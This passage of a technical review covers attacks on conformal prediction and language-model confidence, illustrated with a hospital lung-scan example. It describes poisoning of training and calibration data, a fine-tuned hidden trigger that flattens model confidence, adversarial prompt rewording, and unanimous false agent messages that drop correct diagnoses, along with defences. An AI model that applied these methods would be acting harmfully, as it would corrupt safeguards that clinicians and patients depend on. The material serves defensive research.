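Conformal prediction uses some labelled cases to train the model and others to set the threshold. Corrupting the training cases makes the model worse, but the hospital still measures the model's errors on clean calibration scans and sets the threshold accordingly. If the calibration cases are corrupted, the hospital sets the threshold from a false measurement.

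### Why poisoned training data rarely reduce coverage

The proof of marginal coverage treats the model as fixed, so the guarantee holds however the model was trained. If poisoning makes the lung-scan model give true diagnoses lower probabilities, it does so on the calibration scans too, and the threshold rises. If the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.93, the hospital lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07, instead of at least 0.20. The lists are longer, but 90% of them still contain the true diagnosis.

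Scholten and Günnemann point out an exception. An attacker who knows which scans the hospital will calibrate on can make the model perform better on those scans than on new ones, for example by adding labelled copies of them to the training data. A model that has memorised the copies might give the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.90 on 18 of the 19 calibration scans. The threshold would then be 0.10 or lower, and a new patient with predicted probabilities of 0.62 for benign, 0.25 for tumour and 0.13 for infection would get an empty list. Full conformal prediction is more vulnerable because it uses the same cases for training and calibration.

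An attack on a few chosen patients also barely affects coverage. If it ruins the lists of five patients in 1,000, coverage falls by at most half a percentage point.

### Changing the lists of chosen cases

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The attacker can't see the developer's model or training data, and can't alter the images the model will later classify. The attack has four steps.

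1. Collect similar data, train a stand-in model on part of it and calibrate on the rest.
2. Choose the target images whose prediction sets should change.
3. Alter a small share of the training images, by at most 16/255 per pixel, so that a model trained on them gives the targets longer or shorter sets.
4. Get the altered images into the developer's training data.

Step 3 is difficult because set size changes in jumps, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues therefore optimise a smooth substitute, based on how far the score of each unwanted answer lies from the calibration scores. They also avoid retraining the model after every adjustment by estimating how the altered images would shift its weights. When they poisoned 2% of the training data, the fastest version of their attack took 19 minutes, compared with 495 for an existing poisoning method.

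On CIFAR-10, with the score 1 − p, the targets' prediction sets averaged 2.0 classes before the attack. Poisoning 2% of the training data shrank them by 48%, to about 1.04 classes. With RAPS, the average fell from 2.84 classes to about 1.3. Poisoned training data therefore doesn't always make prediction sets larger, and in these tests overall coverage stayed about the same and the model's top answers rarely changed.

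These results need some discounting, because adding random noise to the same share of images also shortened the targets' sets, by up to about 32%. The targets seem to have started with unusually long sets, and any retraining may shorten some of those. The attack is also designed to keep the model's answer correct, so many of the shortened sets probably still contained the correct answer. Li and colleagues say that their method can also remove a chosen answer whether or not it is right, which would be far more dangerous for a patient with a tumour.

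They tested three existing defences against poisoning. The table shows how much the attack shortened the targets' sets when 2% of the training data was poisoned.

| Defence | 1 − p | APS | RAPS | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 54% | 49% |
| Training on randomly altered images | 34% | 32% | 49% | 26% |
| Adversarial training on poisoned images | 39% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
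| Removing suspicious images during training | 38% | 33% | 42% | 38% |

The last column is for the method of Gendler and colleagues, which protects against altered inputs but evidently not against altered training data. None of the existing defences stopped the attack, but adversarial training halved its effect in the last column, so Li and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the defences ineffective.

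Getting altered data into a training set is easier than it sounds if the developer collects training data from public sources. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that edits Wikipedia just before the site's periodic snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edits. The paper also proposes a statistical test that provably detects poisoning better than guessing, but the test is for attacks that plant a hidden trigger, which the attack by Li and colleagues doesn't need.

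### How far a few calibration scores move the threshold

An attacker who can reach the calibration data needs no optimisation. Suppose the hospital has n calibration scores and uses the k-th smallest as its threshold, and the attacker replaces m of the scores. At least k of the scores in the corrupted set are at or below the new threshold. At most m of those are the attacker's, so at least k − m are clean. The new threshold therefore can't be lower than the (k − m)-th smallest clean score, however the attacker chooses the replacements. A new patient's true score is at or below that one with probability (k − m)/(n + 1), so

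coverage ≥ (k − m)/(n + 1).

The attacker reaches this limit by replacing the highest scores with low ones. In the lung-scan example, n is 19, k is 18, and the five highest scores are 0.52, 0.60, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.91. The last column shows the list for the patient with values of 0.62 for benign, 0.25 for tumour and 0.13 for infection.

| Attack | Threshold | Lowest probability kept | Coverage | List |
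|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90% | benign, tumour |
| Highest score replaced by 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 85% | benign |
| Two highest replaced by 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 80% | benign |
| Lowest score replaced by 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 95% | all three |
| Two lowest replaced by 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | all three |

Replacing one calibration score is enough to remove the tumour from this patient's list of possible diagnoses, and setting two scores to the maximum puts every diagnosis on every patient's list.

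Changing two labels does as much harm as the attack in the third row. For the scan that scored 0.91, the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of only 0.09. The other two diagnoses share the remaining 0.91, so one of them has at least 0.455. If the attacker relabels the scan with that diagnosis, its score drops to 0.545 or less. Relabelling the scan that scored 0.80 the same way lowers its score to 0.60 or less. The threshold is then 0.60. These changes are hard to spot because the new labels match the model's top predictions.

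A well-meaning employee could do similar damage by deleting calibration scans on which the model and the label disagree, because they assume the labels are wrong. Deleting the two hardest scans leaves 17, so the threshold becomes the highest remaining score, 0.69, and coverage falls to 85%.

Each calibration case has less influence when there are more of them. The effect of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can replace cases or only add them. The next table shows the effect of changing 50 cases when the hospital starts with 999 and wants 90% coverage.

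| Change to 50 cases | Threshold's rank among clean scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hardest with very easy ones | 850 | 85.0% |
| Delete the hardest | 855 | 85.5% |
| Add very easy ones | 895 | 89.5% |
| Add ones the model gets badly wrong | 945 | 94.5% |
| Replace the easiest with ones the model gets badly wrong | 950 | 95.0% |

An attacker who can only add calibration cases can barely reduce coverage, because the hard cases are still in the calibration set. Adding cases works better for lengthening the model's lists of possible answers.

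When each group has its own threshold, an attacker can reduce a group's coverage by corrupting fewer scores. If the hospital sets a tumour threshold using 99 scans of patients with tumours, replacing five scores reduces those patients' coverage from 90% to 85%. With one threshold for all 999 scans, replacing five scores reduces overall coverage by half a percentage point.

Pooling data between hospitals gives attackers another opening. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 100 scores, and one of them reports a score of 1 for every scan. The threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores. Only 900 are honest, so the threshold is 1 and every list at all ten hospitals contains every diagnosis. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose a defence for this setting in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*. They prove that its coverage approaches the chosen level despite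 malicious participants, and they estimate the number of malicious participants when it is unknown. Their tests included healthcare data.

### Allowing for altered calibration cases

A hospital that expects at most m replaced scores can defend against them by using the (k + m)-th smallest score as its threshold. By the same counting argument, this threshold is never lower than the k-th smallest clean score, so coverage stays at 90% or more. With 999 cases and m = 10, the hospital uses the 910th score, and its lists are about as long as if it had asked for 91% coverage. This defence needs at least (m + 1)/α − 1 calibration cases. Withstanding two replacements at 90% coverage takes 29 cases, so a hospital with only 19 would have to list everything.

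*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, which introduced CAS, gets a lower threshold by assuming that each altered scan changed only slightly. To find the highest threshold the clean data could have had, given the data the hospital received, it computes how far an allowed change could have moved each scan's score, then finds the m scans whose correction would raise the threshold most.

Suppose an attacker may have altered two of the 19 scans, moving each score by at most 0.05. The received threshold is 0.80 and the next score is 0.91. The clean threshold was at most 0.85, so the hospital lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The patient in the example still gets "benign or tumour" instead of the full list that the simple defence would require.

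CAS handles altered labels the same way, by computing the score each scan would have with every other label. This probably saves less, because a wrong label can change a score a lot. In either case, the hospital can combine the corrected threshold with protection against altered inputs. Scholten and Günnemann note that CAS doesn't cover an attacker who adds or deletes calibration cases.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

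Scholten and Günnemann's method handles added, deleted and relabeled examples in both the training and the calibration data. It also aims for a stronger guarantee than coverage: for a particular patient, such an attack can't remove any answer from the list that clean data would have produced. A separate guarantee is that the attack can't add an answer to that list.

For calibration, a fixed rule based on each image's pixel values splits the cases into groups, so adding or deleting a case affects only one group. Each group yields its own threshold and list of answers. With 22 groups and 90% coverage, the final list contains the answers that appear on at least 18 of the 22 lists. Four corrupted cases can affect at most four lists, so an answer that appears on all 22 stays on the final list, but five could remove it. Adding an answer that appears on only two lists is harder, since it needs 16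 more.

They split the training data in the same way and train a separate classifier on each part. An answer's score depends on how many classifiers vote for it, and one poisoned image can change at most one vote because it affects only one classifier. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images.

| Poisoned data | Groups | Coverage without attack | Average list | Corrupted cases | Lists that provably can't lose an answer |
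|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | over 31% |

Against 15 corrupted calibration cases, over 87% of the lists in the first setting provably can't gain an answer.

The vote may not be worth having when only the calibration data are at risk. With 1,000 calibration cases and one ordinary threshold, replacing four scores moves the threshold by at most four ranks and lowers coverage by at most 0.4 percentage points. A patient's list can lose an answer only if that answer's score falls within those four ranks, which is probably true of few patients.

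The proof that voting preserves 90% coverage also has a gap. It treats the groups' lists as independent, but they are all for the same patient, and if the scan is unusual, many lists are likely to miss the true diagnosis together. With 100 groups of nine cases, the smallest the method allows, each group's threshold is the highest of its nine scores, and an answer has to appear on at least 86 lists. If the score of a patient's true diagnosis is higher than 85% of the population's, all nine scores in a group are lower with probability 0.85⁹, or 23%. The true diagnosis then appears on only about 77 lists and is left out. Coverage in this example is about 80%. The experiments used larger groups, and measured coverage was 90% to 92%.

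With protection against training poisoning, the average list has 3.18 classes, more than three times as many as in the calibration setting, because each classifier learns from a hundredth of the data. On CIFAR-100, splitting the training data into only ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average list had more than 42 classes. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet reduced the average to about 18 classes with 100 parts, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the ImageNet data. Training 100 small CIFAR-10 models took 2.4 hours in total, slightly less than training one large model.

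The guarantee also covers very few poisoned images. The smallest attack by Li and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training data. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that would be about 250 images, roughly 60 times as many as the guarantee allows.

Some of this shortfall comes from assuming that a single poisoned case can flip a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead computes how many changed labels each classifier can withstand. Suppose 60 of 100 classifiers vote for "tumour" and 40 for "benign". If one changed label can flip a vote, an attacker needs 11 to give "benign" the majority. If flipping each vote takes at least three changed labels, the attacker needs at least 33. The paper applies this method to single answers, but the same reasoning might strengthen guarantees for prediction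 sets.

Yang and colleagues presented another method based on splitting and voting, the *Ensemble Conformal Predictor* (EnCP), at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It guarantees robustness to a limited number of poisoned training or calibration cases. Any method that trains on small parts of the data is likely to face the same trade-off between protection and list length.

### Random errors do less damage

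Calibration labels contain mistakes even without an attack. If the mistakes are random, they usually make the lists too long. The model tends to give a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis a low probability, so its score is high and raises the threshold. Suppose 5% of the labels in a large calibration set are wrong and all of those have scores above the threshold. The threshold has to be at or above 90% of all the scores, which is 90/95 of the correctly labelled ones, so coverage is 94.7%.

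This doesn't work if the model makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the scans. Suppose radiologists recorded 50 early tumours as benign among 999 calibration scans. The model learned from similar labels, so it gives those scans a 95% probability of being benign. With correct labels, their scores would be among the highest, but they are only 0.05. This has the same effect as an attacker replacing the 50 highest scores with low ones, and true coverage is 85%. If the hospital checked coverage on new scans labelled by the same radiologists, it would still measure about 90%.

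*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) analyses how random corruption affects the length of prediction intervals. In Huber contamination, each case has a probability δ of being replaced by a draw from another distribution. An attacker can make that distribution as harmful as they like but can't choose which cases are replaced.

For calibration data, they derive exactly how far this can move the threshold. In a large calibration set with a 90% target, the corrupted threshold lies between two quantiles of the clean scores,

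(0.9 − δ)/(1 − δ) and 0.9/(1 − δ).

The lower limit applies if all the corrupted scores are zero, and the upper limit if they are all very high. The table applies these limits to a model whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share corrupted | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90% |
| 2% | 3.27 | 3.48 | 89.8% to 91.8% |
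| 5% | 3.24 | 3.88 | 89.5% to 94.7% |
| 9% | 3.20 | 5.09 | 89.0% to 98.9% |
| 10% | 3.19 | no limit | 88.9% to 100% |

Random corruption hardly reduces coverage, but it can make intervals uselessly long. They can become arbitrarily long once the corrupted share of the data reaches the error rate α, so a hospital that asks for 99% coverage can tolerate less than 1% corruption.

Corrupted training data have no such breaking point in this analysis. The error in interval length grows at most in proportion to the corrupted share times the model's sensitivity to individual cases. This assumes that changing a few training cases can't change the model's predictions much, which may not be true of a large neural network. In simulations with 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration cases, the error rose steadily with training corruption, but sharply as calibration corruption approached 10%.

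Zhang and colleagues also tested more ordinary kinds of calibration corruption, such as shifted values and unusually noisy measurements, on four real datasets. Intervals generally changed more as corruption increased, but in the results for the dataset on abalone age, they mostly changed less than in the worst case.

Calibrating with an error rate of α(1 − δ) is enough to keep coverage at 1 − α when a fraction δ of the cases is randomly corrupted. This correction comes from earlier work by Barber and others. Zhang and colleagues show that no weaker correction is always enough, even with a very large calibration set. With 5% corruption and a 90% target, the hospital calibrates for 90.5% coverage. If an attacker can choose which 5% of the cases to replace, the hospital has to calibrate for 95%.

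## Language models: confidence changed by wording, context or fine-tuning

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including the question, the operator's instructions, retrieved documents and messages from other programs. An attacker who controls any of that text may be able to change the model's confidence without altering a scan or any calibration data. Someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) can change its confidence more directly.

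### Three ways to read a language model's uncertainty

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question lists three diagnoses as options A, B and C, the probabilities of those letters can serve as probabilities for the diagnoses, and conformal prediction works as before. Longer answers are harder because the model splits its probability among many wordings of the same diagnosis. Many commercial models also don't show users the token probabilities.

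A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 15 models 200 questions with four options each and calculating their Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. Even a reasonably accurate model can do that badly if it is overconfident. A model that is right on 60% of questions but always states 90% scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

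Language models can state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. A human who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would miss many of the mistakes. This was a single, unusual task, so it doesn't show how the same models would do on medical questions.

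The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Suppose four of five answers are "pneumonia" and one is "heart failure". Grouped by meaning, the answers have an entropy of 0.50. If all five were "pneumonia", the entropy would be zero. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that the entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer five times.

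The three methods can give conflicting results for the same answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Stated confidence can also drift without an attacker. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78% over five conversation turns. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant drift.

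### Why limits on pixel changes don't carry over to text

A small enough change to a pixel is invisible, but the number of words changed in a text doesn't show how much its meaning has changed. Deleting "no" from "no sign of a tumour" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning.

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu therefore limit the change in meaning. Their attacker looks for the wording x̃ of a question x that gives the lowest stated confidence, subject to

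Sim(x, x̃) > τ,

where Sim scores how similar two texts are in meaning and τ is the lowest score allowed. This limit is only as good as the similarity score, and a high score doesn't prove that the correct answer is still the same. The certificates for images don't carry over directly either, because nobody can add a little normally distributed noise to a word.

A limit on changes to the question also doesn't cover text that an attacker places around it. An attacker who adds a false message without changing the question stays within any such limit.

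Models that read images as well as text are still vulnerable to attacks that alter an image's pixels. Small classifiers can estimate such a model's confidence from its internal activity, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to protect these classifiers by training them on attacked images. The classifiers became more robust only by becoming less informative about which answers were right.

### Attacks on stated confidence

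Obadinma and Zhu tested their attacks mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using medical, general-knowledge and reasoning questions. They asked the models for their confidence in four ways, such as directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results of one attack, which randomly replaces, swaps or removes words in the question and keeps the changes that lower confidence.

| Model | Average fall in confidence | Questions on which it fell | Average fall on those | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
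|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 points | 43% | 17.6 points | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 33% | 13.2 points | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 38% | 11.1 points | 13% | 33% |

The average fall in confidence is modest, but a fall of 17.6 points could take an answer's confidence from 90% to 72.4%, below an 80% deferral threshold. Unlike most of the image attacks described earlier, this attack often changes the answer too.

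Another attack adds a string of words to the operator's instructions, where it affects every later question. Against Llama-3-8B, it lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points across all the tests and by 29.5 points in the worst-affected test. It also changed 56% of right answers, but adding randomly chosen words about uncertainty changed 45% while barely moving average confidence. Most of the changed answers are therefore probably due to the instability of this small model, and only the fall in confidence is clearly due to the attack.

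Stated confidence was hard to change partly because it depended little on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu removed most of a question's words, average confidence changed by less than 15%, although the answers changed often. A score that stays high when most of the question is missing is robust but of little use to a physician. Confidence did change a lot when they added phrases telling the model to be more or less confident.

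The defences tested did little good. Rewording the prompt before the model reads it changed confidence on many harmless prompts as well, and filters for suspicious text missed most of the attacks.

All these attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu left attacks that raise it to later work because the models were already so confident that there was little room to increase it. Attacks that raise confidence in wrong answers would be more dangerous for a hospital. The models tested are also old, and the 2026 studies of stated confidence described above did not test attacks, so they don't show whether newer models resist such attacks better.

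### A hidden trigger in a fine-tuned model

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) described an early attack on the model itself in *Uncertainty is Fragile*. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so that a trigger in the question, which could be a particular phrase or style of writing, would make the models spread their probability almost evenly over the answer options. The models usually still gave the same answer as before, and they behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

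For a patient with three possible diagnoses, the probabilities might change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The top diagnosis stays the same, but its probability is useless for deciding whether to trust that diagnosis. If the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20, it grows from two diagnoses to all three. Coverage doesn't fall. A hospital that tests the model without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

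With a simple phrase as the trigger, the attack worked on 100% of test questions for three of the models and 97.2% for the fourth. Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how large the increases were. The models had learned the trigger from general questions, but it mostly worked on questions from US medical licensing exams too. The exception was Mistral-7B, where the success rate fell to 57.2%.

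### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

Several language models can work on a case together, each reading what the others wrote. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied an attacker who controls the messages the target model reads from the others. The attacker can't see the target model's internals or calibration data and doesn't change the question.

Suppose a model reads a written description of a patient and gives probabilities of 0.62 for a benign spot, 0.25 for a tumour and 0.13 for an infection. The hospital has calibrated the model on cases that the model answered alone, and the physician sees only diagnoses with probabilities above a cut-off of 0.20, so the list is "benign or tumour". The model then reads the same description followed by six messages from other agents, all of which name "benign". Its probabilities might change to 0.85, 0.10 and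 0.05. The physician would then see only "benign", and if the patient has a tumour, the list would omit the correct diagnosis.

Hu and Su gave four open models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They calibrated on the models' solo answers, then showed the models similar questions with six made-up messages, such as one saying that "Mary" thinks the answer is B. The table shows coverage averaged over three runs with different messages.

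| Messages | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All name the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Mixed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All name the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Only unanimous wrong messages reduced coverage. Giving one of the six speakers a title, such as lab supervisor, made almost no difference. With a 99% target, coverage didn't fall, but only because the prediction sets included nearly every option.

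The guarantee fails because the model scored the calibration questions without the messages and the new questions with them, so the two groups were no longer comparable. In one run, the messages removed the correct answer from the set in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%. This net loss of 16.6 points lowered coverage from 90.1% to 73.5%.

### Attacking only the least confident questions

An attacker can greatly reduce coverage on some questions with little effect on average coverage. Hu and Su tested this on a single system, made by averaging the four models' probabilities and calibrating the result. The attacker first asks the system the questions without any messages, then attacks only the 10% on which it is least confident. Coverage on those questions falls from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage falls only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

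In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 48 of the 100 attacked patients would then get a list without their true diagnosis, compared with 8 before the attack. These are the patients whose physicians most need a reliable list. Across all patients, the number of lists without the true diagnosis would rise from 99 to 140. A hospital could easily dismiss this four-point fall in coverage, because coverage already varies by about three points when it calibrates on 99 cases.

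These questions had 92% coverage until the attack. An earlier section explained that no method can promise coverage for every group, but that limit did not cause this drop.

An attacker can find effective targets without the system's confidence scores. Attacking the tenth of questions with the largest prediction sets reduced coverage on those questions by 37.9 points. The reduction was 36.4 points when an unrelated model was used to choose the questions and 14.3 points when they were chosen at random.

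Hu and Su stress that an attacker can choose the questions without knowing the correct answers. But the messages in their experiment always named a wrong answer, which an attacker who doesn't know the correct one can't be sure of doing. If the attacker picked one of four options at random, a quarter of the attacks would name the correct answer. Assuming coverage stayed at 92.2% for those, coverage on the attacked tenth would be about 0.75 × 51.9 + 0.25 × 92.2 = 62%. That is still a serious loss, and an attacker who wants one particular diagnosis missed may well know the correct answer.

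### Why the standard repairs fail

When new cases differ from calibration cases, a common repair is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a question x is

w(x) = (how common x is in use)/(how common x was in calibration).

In this attack the questions are equally common in both, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays where it was.

Counting the messages as part of the input would make the inputs differ, but none of the hospital's calibration cases came with such messages, so it would have no cases to give more weight to. Hu and Su add that the attacker can change the messages after seeing how the hospital responds, so the hospital would be estimating a distribution that the attacker controls.

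Another repair is to calibrate each model separately, a form of Mondrian calibration. The table compares a threshold shared by all four models with a separate one for each. The target is 90%, and the messages are unanimous and wrong.

| Model | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Answers switched | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 16% | 91% | 90% |
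| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 31% | 68% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 49% | 99% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 76% | 38% | 61% |

Separate thresholds helped Qwen and Mistral, but three of the four models still fell well short of 90%, because each threshold still came from solo answers. Separate thresholds also showed that the messages affected Llama, which had looked immune under the shared threshold. That threshold was a probability of only 0.0004, because the other three models often gave correct answers almost no probability. Llama rarely did, so its correct answers stayed above the shared threshold even when the messages had lowered their probability a lot. With a 95% target, separate thresholds worked much better and brought Qwen back to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%.

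Calibrating on questions that come with wrong messages restores 90% coverage, but it makes the sets larger. For the combined system, the probability cut-off drops from 0.103 to 0.009, and the sets contain an average of 3.1 of the four options instead of 2.4. The model is misled as easily as before, but the sets now exclude so few options that they usually contain the correct answer. Calibrating on perturbed scans has the same drawback. Hu and Su add that the hospital would need to know which cases an attacker will target. If it knew that, it could delete the messages instead.

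An automatic rule that acts when the set contains only one answer, and otherwise passes the case to a human, also became less reliable. It acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of the cases where the messages had changed the combined system's answer from right to wrong.

A hospital could avoid the problem by computing the prediction set before the model reads any messages from the other agents. The guarantee would then hold, but the set would not reflect any useful information in those messages.

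### How general is the effect?

Hu and Su's main results come from four small, older open models. They used only multiple-choice questions and fabricated messages, and did not attack a working system of real agents. Susceptibility varied widely between the models. Gemma's coverage stayed at 90% on average but fell to 71% on questions where the correct answer had been only just above the cut-off.

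There is little reason to expect size alone to help. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model Hu and Su tested, had 63% coverage with its own threshold, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version. It was also the most confident model before seeing any messages. With APS scores, coverage hardly fell, but the prediction sets contained nearly all four options even without an attack.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) provides broader evidence about answers, but not about coverage. The study tested 23 open models released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models first answered alone, then were told that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. They switched to that answer on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had got right, 54.8% of the hard science questions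 and 71.0% of the questions that asked for a fact in free text.

Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, which would be expected to change more easily. To reduce this effect, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that had stayed correct after one wrong message. Four wrong messages still reversed 14.7% of those answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. More accurate models changed their answers less often, but larger models did not.

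Messages that gave a short reason were slightly more persuasive than bare ones, while messages that expressed great certainty were less persuasive. If a hospital calibrates on bare messages, an attacker could gain a slight advantage by adding a short reason.

Instructions that make a model less likely to change its answers also make it reject good advice. With the best published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on general knowledge but accepted correct advice 15.3 points less often. Asking the model to reason before answering improved both rates, but only in subjects where it could work out the answer. A model can't work out a patient's medical history, so reasoning would probably help less with questions that depend on it.

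Some evidence suggests that uncertainty can reveal an attack. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) inserted false statements into prompts and found that models were more uncertain when they then gave wrong answers. A hospital could treat high uncertainty as a warning sign. But those attacks aimed to cause wrong answers, and an attacker who also checked the model's confidence could keep only the false statements that left it high.

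### Filtering claims in free text

An ordinary prediction set is impractical for a report or summary because there are too many possible answers to list. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead deletes the claims a model is least sure of until those that remain are probably all true.

1. Split each calibration response into separate claims and have people check them.
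2. Give every claim a confidence score, using either the model's stated confidence or the number of times the claim reappears when the model answers again.
3. For each response, record the score of its most confident false claim, or zero if every claim is true.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, with the same k as before.
5. In a new response, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

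With 19 calibration responses and α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. If the new response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, there is at least a 90% probability that the false claim with the highest confidence is at or below the threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a model's summary of a patient's record contains three claims.

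| Claim | Score | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| The scan shows a spot on the left lung | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The spot has grown since March | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The spot is benign | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Without an attack, the filter removes the false claim that the spot is benign. If someone plants notes in the record that call the spot benign and stable, the model may repeat this in every answer. The false claim then passes the filter, which instead removes the true claim that the spot has grown. The physician reads a short summary that supposedly has a 90% chance of being entirely correct.

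Hu and Su did not test claim filters, but their result applies in principle because the filter's threshold is also set using scores measured without an attacker. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the filter gets its scores. Stated confidence and repeated answers both come from a model with the planted text in its context, so neither is an independent check.

Mohri and Hashimoto did not test their method against an attacker. On biographies written by GPT-4, filtering raised the share of responses with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. They used only 50 questions from each of three datasets because they checked every claim by hand.

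In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test. They took responses from models that answer from retrieved reference texts and replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. As the share of replaced claims rose to 50%, the share of filtered responses with no false claims fell sharply below the target. Calibrating on claims from a different language model could also push this share below the target.

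The larger number of false claims explains part of the first result, even if the filter is no worse at spotting each one. Suppose every false claim has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. A response with one false claim then has a 5% chance of still containing a false claim after filtering, and a response with five has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵). So an attacker might succeed by getting the model to make more false claims, without raising the score of any particular one.

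Chen and colleagues then also added false claims to the calibration responses. When the share of false claims was at least as high as in the new responses, the filter met its target again, but it left many more responses empty. An empty response counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so the filter can meet its guarantee without giving the physician any useful information, just as a list of every diagnosis would.

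Chen and colleagues scored each claim with a separate, much smaller model that checks it against the reference text. This worked at least as well as asking a large language model for its confidence, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. But they assumed that the reference text was correct. If an attacker has edited the patient's record, a model that checks claims against it will approve false claims that match the edits. The hospital would have to check claims against something the attacker can't edit, such as the original scan.

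## Checking uncertainty after deployment: online correction, monitoring and audits

Most of the defences above fix the model and its threshold before the first patient arrives. A hospital can also keep comparing its lists with the diagnoses that physicians later confirm, and adjust the threshold or stop using the model if too many lists are wrong. Some of these methods have guarantees that hold even against an attacker, but only on average over many patients. Most of the methods also require someone to learn the true diagnosis.

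### Correcting for a known change

Weighted conformal prediction, the repair that failed against planted messages in the previous section, corrects the threshold when the mix of patients has changed. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by how common such cases are now relative to how common they were at calibration. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new patient's weight, and the new patient is treated as scoring above every calibration case.

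Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients were over 70 at calibration, and 40% are now. A scan from an older patient gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and any other scan gets 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Of the 19 calibration scans in the lung-scan example, four come from older patients, including the one with the highest score, 0.91. The 19 weights add up to 19.25, and a new patient over 70 brings the total to 21.25. Scans scoring at or below the threshold must make up at least 90% of that total, or about 19.1. The 18 scans that score 0.80 or less have a total weight of only 17.25, so the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.91. For a patient with probabilities of 0.62 for benign, 0.25 for tumour and 0.13 for infection, the prediction set now includes all three diagnoses.

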